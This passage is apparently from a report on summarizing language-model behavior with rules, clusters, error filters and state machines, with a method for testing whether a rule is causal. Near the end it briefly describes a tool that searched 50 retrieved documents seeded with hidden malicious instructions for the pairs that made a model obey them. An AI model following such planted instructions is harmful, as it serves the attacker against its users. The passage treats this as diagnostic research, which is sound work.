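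Background rules can stay hidden as long as the program still uses them to work out which other rules follow. The program can also answer a reviewer's questions about rules that aren't on the list and show the steps behind each answer.

Finally, each rule should come with example records, including some that show where it stops applying. For MA → HRW, the supporting record is t2. Record t3 is a medical request that the model answered without apologizing or refusing. Record t5 contains an apology, but the request isn't medical and the model didn't refuse it. These two records show why the rule needs both conditions. If the premise is as short as possible, every condition has at least one such record, because otherwise the analyst could drop the condition and the rule would still hold.

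### How people use such summaries

The best evidence that people can learn from a short list of patterns comes from the December 2025 study by Stringham and colleagues. They showed 20 participants 20 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and asked them whether they would rely on GPT-3.5-turbo for each one. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again in a different order. The researchers measured how accurately participants anticipated the model's failures.

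Accuracy rose for 18 of the 20 participants. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large (0.88 standard deviations). It was greater for people without graduate training in computer science (0.20) than for those with it (0.11).

An earlier experiment by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues found that such teaching did not help people answer MMLU questions with a model's assistance. The two results are compatible, since a person may rightly distrust the model and still not know the answer. Anticipating failures is the more relevant skill for someone who has to decide where a model needs supervision.

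The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues suggest that participants matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Readers of an implication can make the same mistake, because they must decide whether a new request counts as "medical" or "harmful". The definition of each column should therefore be as easy to find as the rule.

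The study was small. After a pilot with crowd workers went badly, the team recruited doctoral students and their friends. No control group judged the questions twice without teaching, so practice may explain part of the gain. The patterns also described where the model often, but not always, fails, so the study is better evidence for short descriptions of behavior in general than for exact rules.

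A second study shows what analysts look for in a list of rules. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) describes a tool that finds groups of records in which an outcome is unusually common. The researchers watched 13 data scientists use it on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers, first to explain why passengers were dissatisfied and then to find where a classifier made mistakes.

The participants disagreed on the best order for the groups. Eleven ranked the groups by how common the outcome was, and seven also ranked them by coverage. Six adjusted the tool's preference for short rules, partly because short rules are easier to explain. One said, "Whatever conclusions you have, you want them to be simple enough." Nine used a map of how the groups overlap, and six of them used it to discard groups that covered almost the same passengers. One cut five groups to three this way. Another saw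 from the map that the chosen groups still missed many errors.

This supports letting reviewers reorder the rules and see what each one adds. But the participants used only one tool, so the study doesn't show that it helped them understand the data better than another summary would have.

No controlled experiment appears to have measured how the number or length of rules affects comprehension. Stringham and colleagues point out that five patterns are harder to learn than one, but they didn't test this. To test it, researchers could give separate groups of reviewers 5, 20 or 80 rules about the same model and have them predict its responses to new prompts.

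### Other ways to summarize the same behavior

The alternatives differ in what they guarantee and in what they need as input.

| Method | Guarantees that nothing is missing | Allows exceptions | Finds attributes nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical basis | Yes, for exact rules among the listed columns | No | No |
| Subgroup discovery | No | Yes | No |
| Learned error filters | No | Yes, if they are rare | Yes |
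| Clusters described by a language model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finite-state machines | Only for common steps, given enough traces | Partly | No |
| Rules about retrieved documents | Yes, for exact rules about up to ten or so documents | No | No |

Subgroup discovery is the closest alternative to an implication basis. It searches for combinations of attributes whose records have an unusually high rate of some outcome. Methods for finding label-descriptive patterns similarly look for combinations of features typical of a label such as "wrong answer".

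Divisi speeds up the search by sampling some records and considering only rules that match at least one of them. For each sampled record, it scores each attribute on its own, keeps the 50 best, and tries adding a second and then a third attribute. By default, it drops groups with less than 1% of the data. It then ranks the rules on records it didn't use in the search, which gives some protection against chance patterns.

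Sivaraman and colleagues applied Divisi to 75,000 records, each containing a prompt and two model responses. The table's 5,000 columns, far more than in any test of the exact algorithms, showed which groups of related words each prompt contained. The search took about six seconds. When a prompt had words from both a group about law enforcement and a group about laws, both responses were unsafe 84% of the time. The rate was 80% with the first group alone and 52% with the second alone. Because these rules have exceptions, an exact basis would include none of them.

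One of Divisi's scores also detects unnecessary conditions. It divides the outcome's rate under a rule by the highest rate under any shorter version of the rule. In the eight-record table, every record with MA is a refusal, so adding the warning (W) can't raise the rate, and AMW → R scores 1. For MA → R, the best shorter version is A → R, with a rate of 3/5. The score is 1/(3/5), or about 1.67, so dropping either condition lowers the refusal rate.

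Subgroup discovery still depends on the columns it receives, whereas a learned error filter can use a condition that nobody had listed. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) collect a model's outputs, find the invalid ones with a checker such as a compiler, and group them by type of error. A second language model then writes small programs that recognize the errors in each group. The system tests each filter on valid outputs and has it rewritten if it rejects too many of them.

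For Qwen2.5-7B writing code in MLIR, a language used in compilers, the system learned 20 filters. The three most active caught 51.7% of the errors, and all 20 caught 74.2%. One filter, which checks for three operators that don't exist, accounted for 35% on its own. This helps a reviewer with little time, since three short filters explain about half of the errors. The errors were less concentrated for Llama 3.1 8B, whose top three filters caught only 22% on the same task.

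A filter resembles an implication from a newly invented attribute to "invalid output", except that it may wrongly reject a few valid outputs. It may also be specific to one model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one filter rejects TypeScript answers that begin with blank space, because these are almost always empty. But Gemma often puts blank lines before correct answers, so the same filter rejects most of Gemma's answers. On average, the MLIR filters caught 69% of errors from the model they were made for and 24% of errors from other models.

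Filters also require a reliable checker, which doesn't exist for most properties of conversations. A simple alternative is to give a language model the failures and have it describe what they share. Stringham and colleagues tried this on seven combinations of a model and a dataset for which they already knew the main failure patterns. Another language model scored how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important.

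An exact rule would also capture little in Stringham and colleagues' data. They searched MathCAMPS, a set of school math problems sorted by skill, for skills where the model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. An implication from a skill to a wrong answer holds only if the model fails every problem that tests the skill. They found a skill with 0% accuracy but excluded it as an outlier.

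*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures before describing them. It writes new test questions with verifiable answers and looks for ones the tested model gets wrong. It represents each failure by the question and a description of the error, then clusters similar failures. A language model describes each cluster from a few typical failures and a few at its edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help keep the description from becoming too broad, much as t3 and t5 do for MA → HRW.

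The system found 11 clusters of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 14 failures in each. An existing set of benchmark questions gave two clusters, averaging 114 failures each. The finer clusters are probably more useful for diagnosis, but the method discards failures that don't fit any cluster, which were about half of the failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% to 46% for four other models. A reviewer who reads only the cluster descriptions therefore misses many of the failures.

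FailureScope clusters test questions mainly by which models fail them, and gives little weight to the questions' subject matter. Saban started with 2,664 questions and 18 models, and kept the 1,253 questions that at least one leading model had failed. These formed 25 clusters, and a language model labeled each cluster from five examples. Most clusters mixed questions from different benchmarks.

The clusters are especially useful for deciding what to examine first. Saban built them without one of the models, then used a small sample of questions to rank that model's weaknesses. The ranking from 50 questions spread across the clusters had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking (1 is perfect), compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions. The advantage disappeared in larger samples, and at 500 questions some other methods did better.

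Unlike the canonical basis, the clusters aren't unique. A repeat run produced 23 instead of 25, although the data were the same.

The order of an agent's actions matters, but a table of crosses doesn't record it. A finite-state machine is a diagram of states with arrows for the possible steps between them. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built such machines, with 7 to 43 states each, from twelve public datasets of agent runs.

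The machine has one state for each kind of action, plus a start state. An arrow leads from one action to another if the second directly followed the first in some run. The program removes an arrow if it represents a step that occurred only once, unless it is the only arrow out of its state. A small machine therefore shows only that the agent has few kinds of action, and its behavior may still be complex.

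Each state in the machine records only the latest action. Suppose every run goes from the user's request to a search, an edit, another search and then execution. The machine has arrows from search to both edit and execution, so it also allows a run that executes code without editing anything. An implication basis with one row per run would include the rule "executes → edits", but not the order of the actions.

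Cho and colleagues prove that, with enough independent runs, the machine will probably contain every step. If 51 kinds of step each occur in at least 1% of runs, 693 runs give a 95% chance of seeing them all. The 95% figure does not cover rarer steps, which may be the ones a safety reviewer cares about most.

The machines can still help reviewers choose which runs to read. Statistics based on the machines' states predicted which runs would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.94 (the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one). The machines are less suited to comparing models. On a set of customer service tasks, a single machine built from the runs of four models reproduced all of each model's runs, so it mostly describes the tools and tasks the models shared.

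*Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis*, from February 2026, directly compares GPT-5 with CREA, a program that computes formal concepts and then clusters the terms in them. The task was finding topics in documents, not summarizing model behavior. When CREA sorted 470 terms from 40 research abstracts into 16 topics, one topic contained 270 terms and the others had 11 to 21 each. GPT-5 produced topics of five terms, as instructed, and they were coherent and easy to read.

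CREA has the advantage that a user can trace every step from the documents to the topics, whereas GPT-5 gives no reliable account of why it grouped certain terms. In a set of programming courses, GPT-5 found a sensible teaching sequence from installation to advanced frameworks, while CREA picked out technical details such as the database type "varchar". The researchers judged the topics themselves, partly on papers they had written, and the uneven sizes arise in the clustering that CREA adds after computing the concepts. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about implications, but it suggests using a language model to word the results of a traceable method.

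For a one-page overview, subgroups, filters and described clusters probably serve a reviewer better than the canonical basis, since most behavior has exceptions. But they can't establish that no other exact rule exists.

### Testing whether a rule is causal

Rules from logged records don't show what causes a response. Some can't be causal in the direction we read them. For example, the rule RW → HM goes from the response to the request, and a response can't cause the request that came before it.

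Even a rule in the right direction may have the wrong premise. Suppose every medical request in a log names a drug and no other request does. "Medical → warning" and "names a drug → warning" then hold for exactly the same records. More logs of the same kind won't show which attribute matters. Five of the 13 data scientists in the study of Divisi similarly wondered whether the attributes in a rule might be there by chance or through a spurious correlation.

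The remedy is to change one attribute of a prompt and keep everything else the same:

1. Choose several prompts that support the rule.
2. Write a second version of each that differs only in the attribute in question, for example by replacing the drug's name with "my medication".
3. Write a third version that changes the wording but keeps the attribute.
4. Send every version several times, and have the judge label the responses without knowing which version they answer.
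5. Compare how often the responses to each version satisfy the rule's conclusion.

The third version is needed because rewording alone can change behavior, as it did in Mittal's tests. If warnings become rare only when the drug's name is missing, the name probably has an effect. Rules between two labels of the response, such as R → A, are harder to test because you usually can't edit the prompt so that only one label changes.

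*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of test for systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. The program keeps the question fixed and runs the model with different combinations of the documents. A typical rule is that whenever documents D2 and D4 are both present, the answer contradicts the medical evidence.

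The program starts with all the documents and works down to smaller combinations. If the answer is acceptable when only D1, D2 and D3 are present, then no subset of those three can guarantee a bad answer, so the program skips those subsets. It finds every exact rule of this form, and the analyst can discard those with unnecessary conditions. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations. In tests on 50 questions, the program needed about 500 model calls to find the rules about which documents ensure a correct answer, and about 250 to find the rules about which missing documents ensure a wrong one.

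These rules come from experiments, so they are better evidence of cause than rules from logs. But each rule applies to only one question, and the program runs each combination just once, although the model's answers can vary. Beyond about ten documents, testing every combination becomes impractical. Rorseth and colleagues describe a shortcut for a case with 50 documents that contain hidden malicious instructions. The program merges the documents into a few large groups, discards the groups that no rule mentions, and splits the rest. It took at most 78 calls to find a pair of documents that together made the model obey the instructions, but it may miss other pairs.

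The same approach would work for the sentences of a prompt. An analyst could remove them in different combinations and add the responses to the behavioral table as new records. A single new record may contradict a rule that was never tested in the ordinary logs.
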